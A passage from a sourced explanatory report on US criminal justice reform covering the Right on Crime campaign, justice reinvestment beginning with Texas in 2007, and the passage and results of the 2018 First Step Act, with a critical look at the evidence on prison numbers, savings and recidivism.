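That is a serious objection to giving the signatories most of the credit. It does not rule out a role for their endorsements, because Republicans had kept building prisons for years while the costs and failures were visible. A legislator may have private reasons to change his vote, such as constituents going to prison or a budget shortfall, but he still needs a public reason that his supporters will accept. The campaign provided one by letting him say that reform was the conservative position.

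We can't tell from the campaign's record how much each contributed. Within months of its launch, the campaign announced in a press release carried by Conservative Daily News (2011) that ten states had passed reforms "aligned" with its statement. But these states had new legislators and large deficits, and several were working with outside analysts. A law could also count as aligned even if its sponsors had never read the statement. To isolate the messenger's effect, one would have to compare similar conservatives who heard the same argument from different people, which isn't possible with only a list of signatures and new laws.

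### What the campaign supports now

Right on Crime is still part of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, and its executive director is Brett Tolman, a former federal prosecutor for Utah. Right on Crime's *Media Resources* says it is working in 14 states, while the foundation's *Criminal Justice* describes the campaign as taking its ideas to 16 states besides Texas. Its list of victories includes the First Step Act of 2018, the main federal reform of the period, and laws in Pennsylvania and Utah that clear some old criminal records. These are the campaign's own claims, and the list covers measures it supported, whether or not its support caused them to pass.

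Much of the campaign's recent work deals with issues that were already familiar in 2010. In 2025 and 2026 it opposed Kentucky's system of court fines and fees, backed a federal bill on the supervision of released prisoners and welcomed a Georgia law that makes it easier for people with convictions to get occupational licences. According to Right on Crime's *National*, its staff have also asked the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines to look at disparities in drug sentences and to make supervision after release less burdensome.

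Some of the campaign's other positions would mean more detention and longer restrictions. It supported an amendment to the Texas constitution, passed in November 2025, that lets judges hold violent offenders before trial, and one of its staff wrote that cashless bail weakens public safety. In April 2026 its policy director asked Congress to adopt a version of Arizona's Kayleigh's Law. Wright (2026), in *Statement of Rachel Wright*, argued for lifetime orders barring people convicted of violent and sexual federal crimes from contacting their victims, even after the sentence and any supervision end. She objected that judges have too much discretion over such protections.

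None of this contradicts the Statement of Principles, which puts public safety and victims first and leaves almost everything else open. The loose wording that helped attract Meese and Bennett in 2010 also leaves room for pretrial detention fifteen years later.

The campaign has also moved closer to President Trump's wing of the conservative movement. Tolman chairs a project on "government weaponization" at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, according to the biography he gave a House committee, *Brett L. Tolman* (2025). In May 2026 the campaign issued a press release supporting the institute's view that a White House ballroom is a national-security priority, an issue that has little to do with sentencing.

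This may mean that Right on Crime is drifting from a reform campaign into a general voice for conservatives, or that it is maintaining its influence among them. People can vouch for an idea only while the group still regards them as members, so when the group changes what it expects of members, they have to keep up or lose their influence. Dagan and Teles warned during the 2016 campaign that Trump's politics could bring back harsher policies. Right on Crime has kept its standing in the party Trump went on to lead, and it still uses some of that standing on behalf of prisoners. It is harder to tell how much of that standing it would risk for a reform the president opposed.

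### The signatories and the people on the payroll

The leading conservative reformers were not policy specialists, so anyone hoping to produce experts should be careful about using the list of signatories as a model. Gingrich could lend his name in an afternoon, but a policy analyst has to give up other jobs and spend years learning the material. Whatever persuades public figures to sign may not recruit analysts.

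The campaign's staff are a better guide to recruitment. Levin started as a young generalist and became an expert because Dunn's gift paid him to work on one subject for years. Nikki Pressley came to the foundation as an intern with degrees in family science and educational psychology. She became an analyst, then Texas state director and chief of staff, and in March 2026 deputy director of the campaign, according to Right on Crime's *Nikki Pressley*. Before joining the campaign, Rachel Wright, the policy director, had worked on criminal appeals for Kentucky's attorney general and spent five years as counsel to Senator Chuck Grassley on the Judiciary Committee. Tolman had also been counsel to that committee.

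These careers suggest finding people either by training someone young inside a trusted institution or by hiring someone who has already worked for the party's politicians and prosecutors. Either way, the expert gets political credentials from an employer and doesn't need a dramatic conversion. But four careers are a small sample, and it includes only ones that went well.

Right on Crime's staff has changed more in its roles than in its size. Ballotpedia's 2015 list has 11 names, including three policy analysts and one state director. In April 2026, Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Staff* listed 12 people with Right on Crime titles, seven of them directors responsible for one or more states. The 2026 list omits some people who appear in the campaign's own publications, so the total is probably higher. The campaign seems to have prioritized hiring people who know a particular legislature.

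Levin is now chief policy counsel at the Council on Criminal Justice, where he helped write a set of principles that 14 organisations from the left and right have adopted, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Marc Levin*. The job depends on being trusted by both sides, and he took it after well over a decade at a conservative think tank.

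## Justice reinvestment: free technical help that both parties accepted

Legislators persuaded by Right on Crime still needed a bill, and someone had to work out why their state's prisons kept filling up. Since the mid-2000s, outside analysts have offered to do that work at little or no cost to the state. Their method, justice reinvestment, uses a state's own data to cut prison growth and spends part of the savings on supervision, treatment or services.

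The analysts came mainly from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Vera Institute of Justice (a research nonprofit) and the Council of State Governments (CSG), the association of state officials that employed Tony Fabelo. In 2010 Pew and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a grant-making office in the federal Justice Department, turned the method into a national programme, the Justice Reinvestment Initiative.

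### From a request to a law

The process started when a state's leaders asked for help. The federal programme required them to set up a bipartisan working group of elected and appointed officials. Outside analysts then looked for the causes of prison growth. A common cause was people failing probation (supervision in the community instead of prison) or parole (supervision after early release). Somebody who breaks the rules of either, for example by failing a drug test, can go to prison without committing a new crime.

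The analysts next drew up policy options and estimated how each would affect prison populations and costs. The working group chose among the options, and the state wrote the chosen ones into law or agency rules. The state could then apply for a second federal grant to carry out the changes. Finally, it was supposed to reinvest the savings and measure the results.

*Justice Reinvestment* (Sabol and Baumann, 2019), an independent review of the programme, explains why both parties accepted it. Containing costs appealed to the right, reducing prison populations appealed to the left, and the emphasis on evidence appealed to anyone who thought government programmes could work.

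### Texas in 2007

Texas went through most of these steps before the federal programme existed. Jerry Madden, the Republican who took over the House Corrections Committee in 2005, knew little about prisons. He said the Republican Speaker, Tom Craddick, had ordered him not to build any. Madden worked with John Whitmire, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Criminal Justice Committee and had helped steer the prison-building of the 1990s. They first passed a plan to shorten probation so officers would have fewer people to supervise. Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing prosecutors' objections, according to National Affairs. Madden then commissioned activists from the left and right to revise it together.

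In 2006 the state's leaders asked CSG for intensive help, and Fabelo led the analysis. In January 2007 the Legislative Budget Board, the legislature's nonpartisan budget office, forecast that the number of prisoners would rise by about 14,300 in five years. The prisons were already about 3,000 over capacity, so Texas would be 17,332 beds short by 2012. Building that many would have cost at least $2 billion. Accounts of the reform often misreport this shortage as an increase of 17,000 prisoners.

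CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment State Brief* reports that the number of people sent from probation to prison rose by 18 per cent between 1997 and 2006, although the number under supervision fell slightly. The analysts also found that more than 2,000 people were waiting for treatment places after the legislature cut treatment funding in 2003, and that the parole board was approving fewer releases than its own guidelines suggested. If the board had followed them, it might have released another 2,252 people in 2005.

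In a later briefing to Texas officials, Fabelo (2011) attributed the growth mainly to policies, not to increases in crime or the state's population. That diagnosis was politically convenient because legislators could slow the growth by paying for treatment and changing how the state supervised people, without first agreeing whether its sentences were too long.

Madden and Whitmire held a rare joint hearing of both chambers in January. They also worked with the Legislative Budget Board to estimate the effects of the options, so sceptical members did not have to rely only on CSG's numbers. In May the legislature passed a package that put $241 million into treatment and alternatives to prison. It paid for 800 residential treatment beds and 3,000 outpatient places for people on probation, and for more treatment inside prisons. It also paid for 1,400 beds in secure facilities where people who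 broke the rules of probation or parole would stay for about 60 days instead of going to prison.

The legislature cut the maximum probation term for drug and property offenders from ten years to five, and this time Perry accepted the change. The legislature also authorised bonds for three new prisons, which the state could build only if the new programmes failed and the budget office judged the prisons necessary. Legislators who feared treatment would fail could vote for the package knowing that the state had a fallback. Steve Ogden, the Republican who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, described the aim as rehabilitating non-violent felons "to leave room to incarcerate the violent".

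### What Texas saved

The budget figures in CSG's brief show a more complicated deal than summaries of the reform usually suggest. Those summaries compare the $241 million with the $523 million that the prison department had requested, which implies that Texas bought treatment instead of prisons at half the price.

| Two-year budget, 2008–2009, in millions of dollars | Department's request | Final budget |
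|---|---|---|
| Treatment and alternatives | 95.4 | 241.0 |
| Other operating costs above the baseline | 427.7 | 215.7 |
| Total operating costs above the baseline | 523.0 | 456.8 |
| Bonds for new prisons | 377.7 | 233.4, if needed |
| Total | 900.7 | 690.2 |

The department's $523 million already included $95 million for treatment but did not include the construction bonds. Legislators more than doubled treatment funding and roughly halved the other additions, which together reduced operating costs by only $66 million. The rest of the saving came from borrowing less. Texas avoided $210.6 million in costs if it went on to build the three prisons, and $444 million if it did not.

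These savings are also measured against a request, not what Texas had been spending. The state still spent $457 million above its baseline. Avoiding a large building programme and the cost of running the new prisons for decades was a real benefit, but it did not free up money to use elsewhere.

CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009) reports that the prison population grew by 529 between January 2007 and December 2008, against a forecast of 5,141. It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the new programmes, because many of them had barely opened. By January 2009, only 309 of the 1,400 beds for rule-breakers were in use. Amarillo opposed a treatment centre in a light-industrial zone, and local leaders blocked or deterred expansions in El Paso and Austin, although both cities usually supported alternatives to prison.

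The parole board had already raised its approval rate from 26 to 30 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in August 2007, before the new budget began. It may have been responding to the criticism of its record or to overcrowding. The following year, the number of parolees returned to prison fell by about a quarter, and the new facilities are a more plausible cause of that drop than of the higher approval rate.

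Some claims about Texas's results were exaggerated. Madden (2009), in *Statement by Representative Jerry Madden*, told a congressional subcommittee that probation revocations to prison had declined by 4 per cent. By CSG's own count, they rose from 23,214 to 24,028, although the revocation rate fell slightly because more people were on probation.

### From poor neighbourhoods to prison agencies

The original proposal for justice reinvestment was more ambitious. Tucker and Cadora (2003) made it in *Justice Reinvestment*, written at George Soros's Open Society Institute. They looked at where prisoners came from. The state was spending $20 million a year to imprison 387 people from The Hill, a neighbourhood in New Haven, and nearly all of them would eventually come home to the same conditions. Tucker and Cadora asked whether that money made The Hill any safer, and proposed moving part of it into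 schools, health care, housing and jobs in such places.

Tucker and Cadora also wanted local governments to control the money spent on imprisoning their residents. States pay for prisons, so a city or county that sends someone to prison avoids the cost of dealing with him. Under their plan, the state would give local governments what it would have spent on prison and charge them for anyone they still sent there. Deschutes County in Oregon had tried this with young offenders, and Tucker and Cadora report that its use of state youth institutions fell by 72 per cent within a year.

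The Open Society Institute asked CSG to help put the idea into practice. In the first pilot, in Connecticut, most of the money taken out of the prison budget went to halfway houses, probation and other parts of the justice system. Kansas planned a project to revive neighbourhoods in Wichita, then abandoned it when the 2008 financial crisis led to budget cuts. Texas put $4.3 million into nurses' visits to low-income mothers, a small sum compared with the $241 million.

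As the original advocates left, the Open Society Institute gave up control and Pew became the lead foundation. According to Dagan and Teles, Pew hired a conservative pollster to test messages and described reinvestment in terms of performance and accountability, as conservatives already did with schools. It also supported conservative advocates in the states where it worked. Adam Gelb, who directed Pew's effort, said that "conservatives hold the cards on this issue".

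Besides politics, Sabol and Baumann point to another reason why the idea narrowed: federal officials preferred programmes with research behind them. Studies supported several ways of supervising and treating offenders, but there was little comparable evidence about rebuilding neighbourhoods. The analysts also knew prisons and probation better than they knew housing or schools. One told researchers, "we're not community redevelopment experts". As a result, states that accepted the free technical help mostly received options the analysts knew how to design.

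The change was complete by the time of the federal programme. Some states reinvested tens of millions of dollars, mostly in treatment and community supervision, but Sabol and Baumann found that none of the 28 states that took part between 2010 and 2016 invested in reviving neighbourhoods or preventing crime outside the justice system.

### Prison numbers

Pew Charitable Trusts' *35 States Reform Criminal Justice Policies Through Justice Reinvestment* (2018) counts 35 states that had changed their policies since 2007, and reports that the total state imprisonment rate fell by 11 per cent over the period. The Sentencing Project's *Decarceration Strategies* (2018) examines five participating states whose prison populations fell by between 14 and 25 per cent, a combined 23,646 people. The report covers those five because their numbers had fallen, so they don't represent the other thirty.

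The official assessments came from the Urban Institute, a research organisation that the federal government paid both to guide the programme and to evaluate it. The second, *Reforming Sentencing and Corrections Policy* (Harvell, Welsh-Loveman and colleagues, 2017), compared each state's prison population with a forecast of what it would have been without reform. The population was below the forecast in 15 of the 18 states with enough data. By this test, a state can succeed even if its prison population grows, as long as it grows more slowly than forecast, so an inflated forecast makes success easier. Sabol and Baumann found no sign that the evaluators had checked the forecasts' accuracy.

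Sabol and Baumann updated an earlier comparison through 2016 and found that imprisonment fell slightly in both participating and non-participating states, but faster in those that had not taken part. This held even without California, which the Supreme Court had ordered to reduce its prison population. In 18 of the 35 participating states, imprisonment had started to fall before the state joined.

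Defenders of the programme replied that it had recruited states with fast-growing prison populations, which would find it harder to show declines. Sabol and Baumann found both fast and slow growers among the early participants, which weakens this reply. But comparing participants with non-participants also has problems. Critics counted Michigan's large decline in the early years as a non-participant's, although The Sentencing Project later counted the state among the programme's successes. Nearly every state was also changing its sentencing laws in this period, so the comparison was not with states that did nothing.

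A better test follows individual states over time. Dollar's doctoral dissertation, *Justice Reinvestment and Mass Incarceration* (2023), used monthly data for four states from 2004 to 2020 and accounted for recessions, the pandemic and other economic strain. It found that the reforms reduced prison populations to varying degrees. An unpublished study of five states, described by Sabol and Baumann, found reductions in some but not others. The programme probably helped in some states but achieved much less than its advocates claimed.

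### Savings and crime

Estimates of savings shrank as real figures replaced forecasts. *Justice Reinvestment Initiative State Assessment Report* (LaVigne, Bieler and colleagues, 2014), the Urban Institute's first assessment, projected savings of $4.6 billion in 17 states over periods of five to eleven years. The second assessment put the total at $1.1 billion for 28 states up to 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods.

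Even the lower figure may be too high. About three-quarters of prison spending goes on salaries, debt and other costs that stay the same when a few prisoners leave. Sabol and Baumann cite an estimate that holding one fewer prisoner saves about a fifth of the average cost per prisoner. If a state spends $30,000 a year per prisoner, it saves about $6,000 a year for each prisoner it no longer holds, until it can close a building and cut staff. Prisons also account for only 2 or 3 per cent of state spending, which limits how much any reform could save a state.

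The evidence on crime is even weaker. CSG Justice Center's *New Analysis Shows Major Reductions in Crime and Recidivism in States* reports that crime fell by an average of 38 per cent between 2008 and 2023 in the 44 states that had taken part by then. But those states make up most of the country, and crime had been falling nationally since the early 1990s. CSG offers no comparison group and concedes that it is difficult to attribute the results to any single policy. The figures count against the fear that these reforms would cause a crime wave, but they can't show that the reforms made anyone safer. When Sabol and Baumann wrote, they could find no peer-reviewed study of the programme's effect on public safety.

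### The inventors object

*Ending Mass Incarceration* (Austin, Cadora and colleagues, 2013) argued that justice reinvestment had shut out the neighbourhoods it was meant to help and had turned into a conservative effort that preserved the existing system. The researchers and advocates who wrote it included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and The Sentencing Project, and the two people who wrote the original proposal for justice reinvestment. They wanted shorter sentences for many crimes, an end to most mandatory minimums, and coalitions of local officials who would press for the changes.

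Their strongest evidence was that the programme left out people serving time for violent crimes, who make up more than half of state prisoners. Its stated aim was to reserve prison space for serious and violent offenders. In 2010, CSG, Pew and the Urban Institute supported two bills in Congress that would have written that priority into federal law, but neither came to a vote. A programme that accepts long sentences for violence can slow prison growth but can't end mass incarceration.

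The providers answered that they had worked where they had expertise, and that probation and parole agencies had faults that needed fixing. Dagan and Teles accept that the approach has limits but think it substantially improved the direction of policy in the states that used it. Sabol and Baumann criticise both sides. They doubt that the original plan could have paid for itself, and cite an estimate that halving the prison population would free only about $10 billion a year nationwide once states had paid for treatment. Legislatures would not have had to spend that money on poor neighbourhoods.

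The reforms can also be defended on political grounds. They needed Republican votes, and shorter sentences for violent crimes would have been very hard to sell to those Republicans. The agreement lasted partly because it avoided this issue, which mattered most for prison numbers. Whether that was a sensible first step or a harmful delay depends on whether anyone could have passed a stronger version, and the critics have no example of a Republican state that did.

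### Keeping the reforms in place

States can weaken a justice reinvestment law without repealing it. They can cut treatment, which is easier to cut than a prison with inmates in it. Texas had helped create its own crisis by cutting treatment in 2003, and as another shortfall approached in 2009, CSG warned that new cuts would probably restart prison growth. States can also offset a reform by raising penalties elsewhere. Sabol and Baumann cite research showing that lighter sentences for some offences tended to come with heavier ones for others.

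CSG lists 37 states that changed their policies under the programme, 14 of them more than once. Louisiana did so in 2011, 2017 and 2021. States may have returned for more help because they liked the first round or because it failed, and the dates alone don't show which.

Federal money made this repeated help possible. CSG pointed to Texas and Kansas to persuade members of the House to expand the funding, and Madden asked for the money in his 2009 testimony. Congress approved the first $10 million for 2010, and federal spending had passed $160 million by 2017. The Justice Department then left the programme out of its budgets for 2019 and 2020, but states were still passing new measures under it in 2023. Still, a state that relies on outside analysts depends on a grant that its legislature doesn't control.

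### Analysts and officials

The evaluations counted laws, prisoners and dollars but not the people who learned from the programme, so the case for justice reinvestment as a source of talent rests on a few careers and on what the programme required of states.

Madden is the clearest example of an official who learned by doing. He was a novice on prisons in 2005, and four years later he explained to Congress how probation failures drive prison growth. Without becoming a statistician, he learned enough to do what policy experts need from a committee chairman: question the analysts, defend the results to other Republicans and ask for more of the same help.

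States also had to show that they could track their reforms and project their prison populations with and without the reforms. Texas set up a legislative committee to monitor the 2007 changes and supply nonpartisan research. Such arrangements can outlast the officials who created them and give later analysts a place to work. At least 21 of the 28 states in the federal programme required officials to create or use formal assessments of an offender's risk, so the methods spread well beyond the working groups.

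A state that relies on free help may never develop its own capacity for data analysis. CSG has since recruited for a Resident Analyst Program intended to increase that capacity in state corrections departments. An analyst inside a department can answer the next chairman's questions without waiting for a grant, but a governor can eliminate the job, as Fabelo found in 2003.

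## How left and right combined to pass the First Step Act

Only Congress can change federal criminal law, so state reforms could not shorten federal sentences. Congress changed that law through the First Step Act, which President Trump signed on 21 December 2018. The Senate passed it by 87 votes to 12 and the House by 358 to 36. Some groups that welcomed the Senate vote had lobbied against an earlier version that spring.

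### What the law changed

*The First Step Act of 2018* (James 2019), a guide written for Congress, describes the law's changes to how people leave federal prison and to the prison terms judges must impose.

The act required the Justice Department to build a system that rates each prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high and matches prisoners with suitable programmes. A prisoner can earn ten days of credit for every 30 days in a programme, and five more if their risk is minimum or low and has not risen over two assessments. Prisoners use the credits to move sooner to home confinement or a halfway house, and can use up to a year of them to start supervised release (supervision after prison) earlier. At the full rate, a prisoner earns nearly a year of credit for two years in programmes.

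Dozens of offences disqualify a prisoner from earning credits, including violent crimes, sex offences, terrorism and high-level drug dealing. Prisoners rated medium or high risk generally need the warden's approval to use their credits.

The act also made four changes to sentencing:

- The mandatory minimum for a drug trafficker with one earlier qualifying conviction fell from 20 years to 15, and for one with two or more it fell from life to 25 years. Fewer drug convictions now qualify, but serious violent felonies do.
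- The "safety valve", which lets judges go below the minimum for low-level, nonviolent drug offenders, now covers people with minor criminal records as well as those with almost none.
- Prosecutors can no longer "stack" gun charges from a single case to trigger a 25-year minimum meant for repeat offenders.
- People sentenced for crack cocaine before 2010 can ask a court to apply the lighter penalties that Congress adopted that year.

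Of these four, only the crack provision helped people already serving the longer sentences. The act also increased the ordinary sentence reduction for good behaviour. The federal Bureau of Prisons had allowed 47 days a year, and prisoners now get up to 54, according to the defence lawyers' association NACDL.

### A prison bill without sentencing reform

The rehabilitation part of the act started as a 2013 bill by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. Senators later combined it with sentence reductions in the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, *Landmark Whitehouse Criminal Justice Reform Bill Clears Senate*, 2018). The 2015 version of that bill never reached a vote on the Senate floor.

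Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, whose father had served time in federal prison, took up the cause in the White House. The bill that came before the House in May 2018 left out the sentencing changes. This made it easier for Republicans to support, since they could vote for rehabilitation without reducing the penalty for any crime. Van Jones, a CNN host who had worked for President Obama and co-founded the reform group #cut50, was willing to accept a prison bill on those terms. FreedomWorks, a free-market group with ties to the Tea Party, was too. In *Debunking More Myths About the FIRST STEP Act and Recidivism* (2018), FreedomWorks complained that the bill's critics were mostly the people who had fought the 2015 sentencing reforms.

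Critics on the left wanted more sentencing reform. In April the ACLU and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee with 62 other groups to oppose any prison bill without sentencing changes (ACLU, *Civil and Human Rights Groups*, 2018). By 21 May, 108 organisations had joined the Leadership Conference in asking the whole House to vote no. Their letter, *Vote “No” on The FIRST STEP Act*, argued that the Bureau of Prisons could make most of the changes without a new law. The ACLU (2018) warned House leaders that it would include the vote in its scorecard of members.

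These groups also feared that passing the easier half of reform would use up the political will needed for the harder half. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Letter to Congress on the FIRST STEP Act* called the moment a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for comprehensive reform. Supporters of the House bill could point to the failure in 2015 and argue that holding out for comprehensive reform would fail again.

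The House passed the bill overwhelmingly, but the critics had more power in the Senate, where sponsors needed Democrats to reach sixty votes. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, had included an earlier opposition letter in a packet for his colleagues. In June, the Leadership Conference asked Senate leaders to take up prison and sentencing reform together (*Civil Rights Advocates Call for Comprehensive, Bipartisan, Justice System Reform*, 2018).

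### The Senate bargain

In November, Durbin and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill that did so. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin Praises Passage Of The First Step Act* (2018) lists four other sponsors: Republicans Mike Lee and Lindsey Graham, and Democrats Cory Booker and Whitehouse.

The civil-rights groups won the four sentencing changes and a concession for immigrants. The House bill would have denied credits to everyone who was "inadmissible or deportable", according to ILRC's *The FIRST STEP Act’s Harmful Impact on Immigrant Communities* (2018), but the final law denies them only to people the government has already ordered removed.

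In return they accepted the risk ratings and the long list of excluded offences, and gave up much of the earlier sentencing bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Correctional Reform and the First Step Act of 2018* (2018) describes broader provisions that the final law left out. These would have let courts apply the new drug and stacking rules to existing prisoners, and reduced the minimum sentence for certain repeat offenders caught with guns from 15 years to ten. The ACLU (2018) called the result "by no means perfect" but praised senators for adding the sentencing reforms.

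Conservatives who had wanted only a prison bill accepted lower mandatory minimums. Grassley gave them a partisan reason to do so, saying that "this Republican president can do something that even President Obama couldn't get done" (*Senate Passes Criminal Justice Reform Bill*, Washington Free Beacon). Many Republicans also wanted to finish before Democrats took control of the House on 3 January, according to Rodgers (2018) in *Senate Passes Trump-Backed Criminal Justice Reform Bill*.

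Prison Fellowship, the ministry Colson founded, supported the bill, and the act lists faith-based classes among the programmes that can earn credit. The Second Chance Act had passed ten years earlier only after its sponsors agreed not to mention such programmes. Police support is harder to document. A campaign press release, *U.S. Senate Passes First Step Act with 87-12 Vote*, lists the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police organisation, among the backers. In *Senate Passes Landmark Criminal Justice Reform* (2018), Republicans on the Judiciary Committee reassured people worried about law enforcement by describing the sentence cuts as limited to "certain low-level, nonviolent offenders".

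The bargain faced a last test on 18 December, when Republican senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed amendments. One would have excluded more offences from credits, and another would have required officials to notify victims before releasing a prisoner. The day before, the ACLU and Families Against Mandatory Minimums had lobbied senators to reject the amendments, alongside FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, part of the Koch network of conservative donors. Reason's *Senate Passes White House-Backed Criminal Justice Bill by Wide Margin* reports that Mark Holden, the general counsel of Koch Industries, thanked senators for passing the bill without the amendments.

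All the amendments failed, but the votes showed that Republican support was weaker than the final tally suggests. According to the Congressional Record, 37 senators voted for one part of the Cotton-Kennedy amendment, including 36 of the Senate's 51 Republicans. Only 12 senators then voted against the bill, so at least 24 Republicans voted for it after backing part of an amendment that the bill's supporters called a poison pill. They may have wanted a record of being tough on crime in case the law went wrong.

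### Objections from right and left

Cotton argued that the bill would release "thousands of serious, repeat and potentially violent felons" within months, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018). He was right about the number. In July 2019 the Justice Department announced that more than 3,100 people would leave federal prisons as the new good-behaviour credit took effect. The Vera Institute of Justice reported that about 900 of them went to other authorities for further detention. But the credit of seven extra days a year shortens a ten-year sentence by only about 70 days, so most of those released would have left soon anyway.

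His objection to shorter sentences for drug traffickers was more substantial, because those cuts amount to years. The best available reply was evidence from an earlier change to the sentencing guidelines. The US Sentencing Commission found that crack offenders released early under that change were not significantly more likely to reoffend (Hunt 2018), though this doesn't settle whether the same is true of other kinds of traffickers.

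Cotton presented the amendment on notifying victims as protecting their rights. Opponents replied that it would force information on people who had chosen not to receive it.

Some black conservatives objected to the sentencing changes for a different reason. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *‘First Step Act’ Criticized by Black Conservatives as Harmful to Minority Communities* (2018) argued that mandatory minimums treat defendants equally and protect minority neighbourhoods from lenient judges. The old crack law is a counter-example, because it applied the same rule to everyone but treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine and fell mainly on black defendants.

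The left's objections to risk scoring have held up fairly well. The Leadership Conference had warned that untested assessments could worsen racial disparities. The U.S. Department of Justice's own review (2024) found that the tool was accurate across racial groups but overestimated the risk of general reoffending for black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. A higher rating makes credits harder to earn and use. The department replies that prisoners can lower their ratings during their sentences, and that those who do reoffend least.

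Critics on the left also thought the exclusions were too broad. The Brennan Center for Justice counts almost 59,000 people whose offences make them ineligible for credits. NACDL argued that many of the excluded prisoners need the programmes most. These prisoners can still take part and earn smaller rewards, such as extra telephone time, but they can't earn the credits, which are the main incentive. Sponsors could do little to shorten the list of exclusions when so many Republicans were voting for Cotton's amendment.

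### What the reoffending figures show

By late January 2024, 44,673 people had left prison under the act, and 9.7 per cent of them had been rearrested or returned to federal custody, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2024). Of everyone released from federal prison in 2019, 44.8 per cent reoffended. The two rates are not directly comparable because they cover different people over different periods.

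The first problem is that the 44,673 people were mostly low-risk, so their reoffending rate would have been low even if the act had done nothing for them. Congress designed the act to favour low-risk prisoners, and 59 per cent of the group came from minimum-security prisons. About 4.5 per cent of those from minimum-security prisons reoffended, against 44.8 per cent of those from high-security prisons. (The department's table also gives 2.8 per cent for the minimum-security group, which does not fit its totals.)

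The follow-up periods also differ. The 2019 figure covers three years after release, whereas some of the people released under the act had been out for only a few weeks. The department warns that its rate is not comparable with ordinary recidivism figures and will rise as more time passes.

The Council on Criminal Justice, the think tank where Marc Levin now works, tried to correct for both problems. Using published totals, *First Step Act* (Bhati, 2024) estimates that people released before the act would have had a recidivism rate of 21.5 per cent if their mix of risk ratings and time since release had matched those of people released under it. The rate for people released under the act was about 55 per cent lower. An estimate from the year before put the gap at 37 per cent, according to NCJA's *Inmates Freed Under First Step Act Had 37% Lower Recidivism Rate*.

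The adjusted comparison is much fairer than the raw one, but Bhati cautions against reading it as an assessment of the law's impact. He had no data on individuals, so people with the same rating may have differed in ways he could not see. The pandemic also disrupted policing and courts and affected the two groups at different points after release.

The prison programmes cannot explain the whole gap. About 46 per cent of the people released under the act had completed none. If they had reoffended at the comparison rate of 21.5 per cent, the overall rate would have been at least 9.9 per cent, slightly above the actual 9.7, even if no one who completed a programme had reoffended. The department's figures also show no clear benefit from completing more programmes, although many of those who completed none were low-risk people with short sentences.

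Advocates on both sides have claimed more than this evidence supports. The Brennan Center called the 37 per cent estimate "proof" that the approach worked. The conservative site RedState made a similar claim in *The First Step Act Is a Resounding Success so Far* (2023). The figures do make it hard to argue that the early releases caused a crime wave. By Bhati's highest estimate, people released under the act accounted for about 0.03 per cent of national arrests from 2020 to 2023.

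Better evidence may not be available soon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2026 that a sound study should follow people released in 2023 for three years. But the Justice Department's duty to report on the act expired in 2025, and in *Federal Prisons* GAO asks Congress to consider extending it. As of its 2024 report, the department had not found any savings from moving people out of prison early.

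In the First Step Act's first year, judges used the wider sentencing safety valve for 1,369 drug offenders who would not have qualified before, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Their sentences averaged 53 months.

### Whether the coalition lasted

In an interview with Frum (2016), in *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*, Steven Teles doubted that conservative support for reform would survive either rising crime or Trump. He worried that Trump had weakened the conservative leaders who vouched for reform, and that he might return to the crime politics of the 1980s.

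Trump endorsed the First Step Act, which gave Republicans a stronger cue to support it than any list of signatories could. But support that depends on one leader can disappear if that leader changes his mind.

The first test came when homicides rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, and reformers could no longer count on the low electoral stakes that had helped them. In 2023 Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, called the act a "jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal, although he had voted for the House version in May 2018. RedState's article that August defended the act after several prominent Republicans attacked it, so the party's supporters were hearing both positions. DeSantis lost the nomination to Donald Trump, who had signed the act, and Congress has not repealed it.

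Trump's second administration has presented the act as his achievement. In May 2025 the Bureau of Prisons (2025) told staff to prioritise home confinement for people who don't need a halfway house. Its director, William Marshall, said the act proved that Trump meant his promise to fight for "the forgotten men and women of this country". In June the Bureau of Prisons (2025) ordered staff to fully implement the First Step Act and the Second Chance Act, and described this as restoring "fiscal responsibility". Brett Tolman of Right On Crime welcomed the order and said that letting prisoners combine time under the two laws would encourage them to finish more programmes.

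The bureau has struggled to carry out these orders. GAO reviewed 29,934 people and found that the bureau had not applied all the time that 21,190 of them had earned toward halfway houses and home confinement (*Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits*, 2026). The bureau could not say how many people still in prison were already eligible to move. Halfway houses are also short of beds. In October 2025 the bureau changed how it calculates transfer dates. Sharman expected this to bring prisoners more concrete results (*BOP Announces New Conditional Placement Date Calculation*).

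GAO also found that the bureau awards credits without checking whether people take part in programmes. An eligible prisoner who has completed certain assessments and not refused a recommended programme keeps earning credits, even if no programme is available. This is fairer to prisoners on waiting lists, but it weakens the bargain that won conservatives' support for the law, in which prisoners would earn their way out by working to change.

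The Supreme Court has also narrowed the act. In 2021 it ruled unanimously that people convicted for the smallest amounts of crack could not seek shorter sentences. Durbin and Grassley had told the Court that they meant the act to cover them, according to Roll Call's *Justices split with Congress on interpretation of landmark drug sentencing law* (2021). In 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that judges deciding on compassionate release cannot consider the act's lower mandatory minimums for people sentenced under the old ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court takes up another case over First Step Act* (2026).

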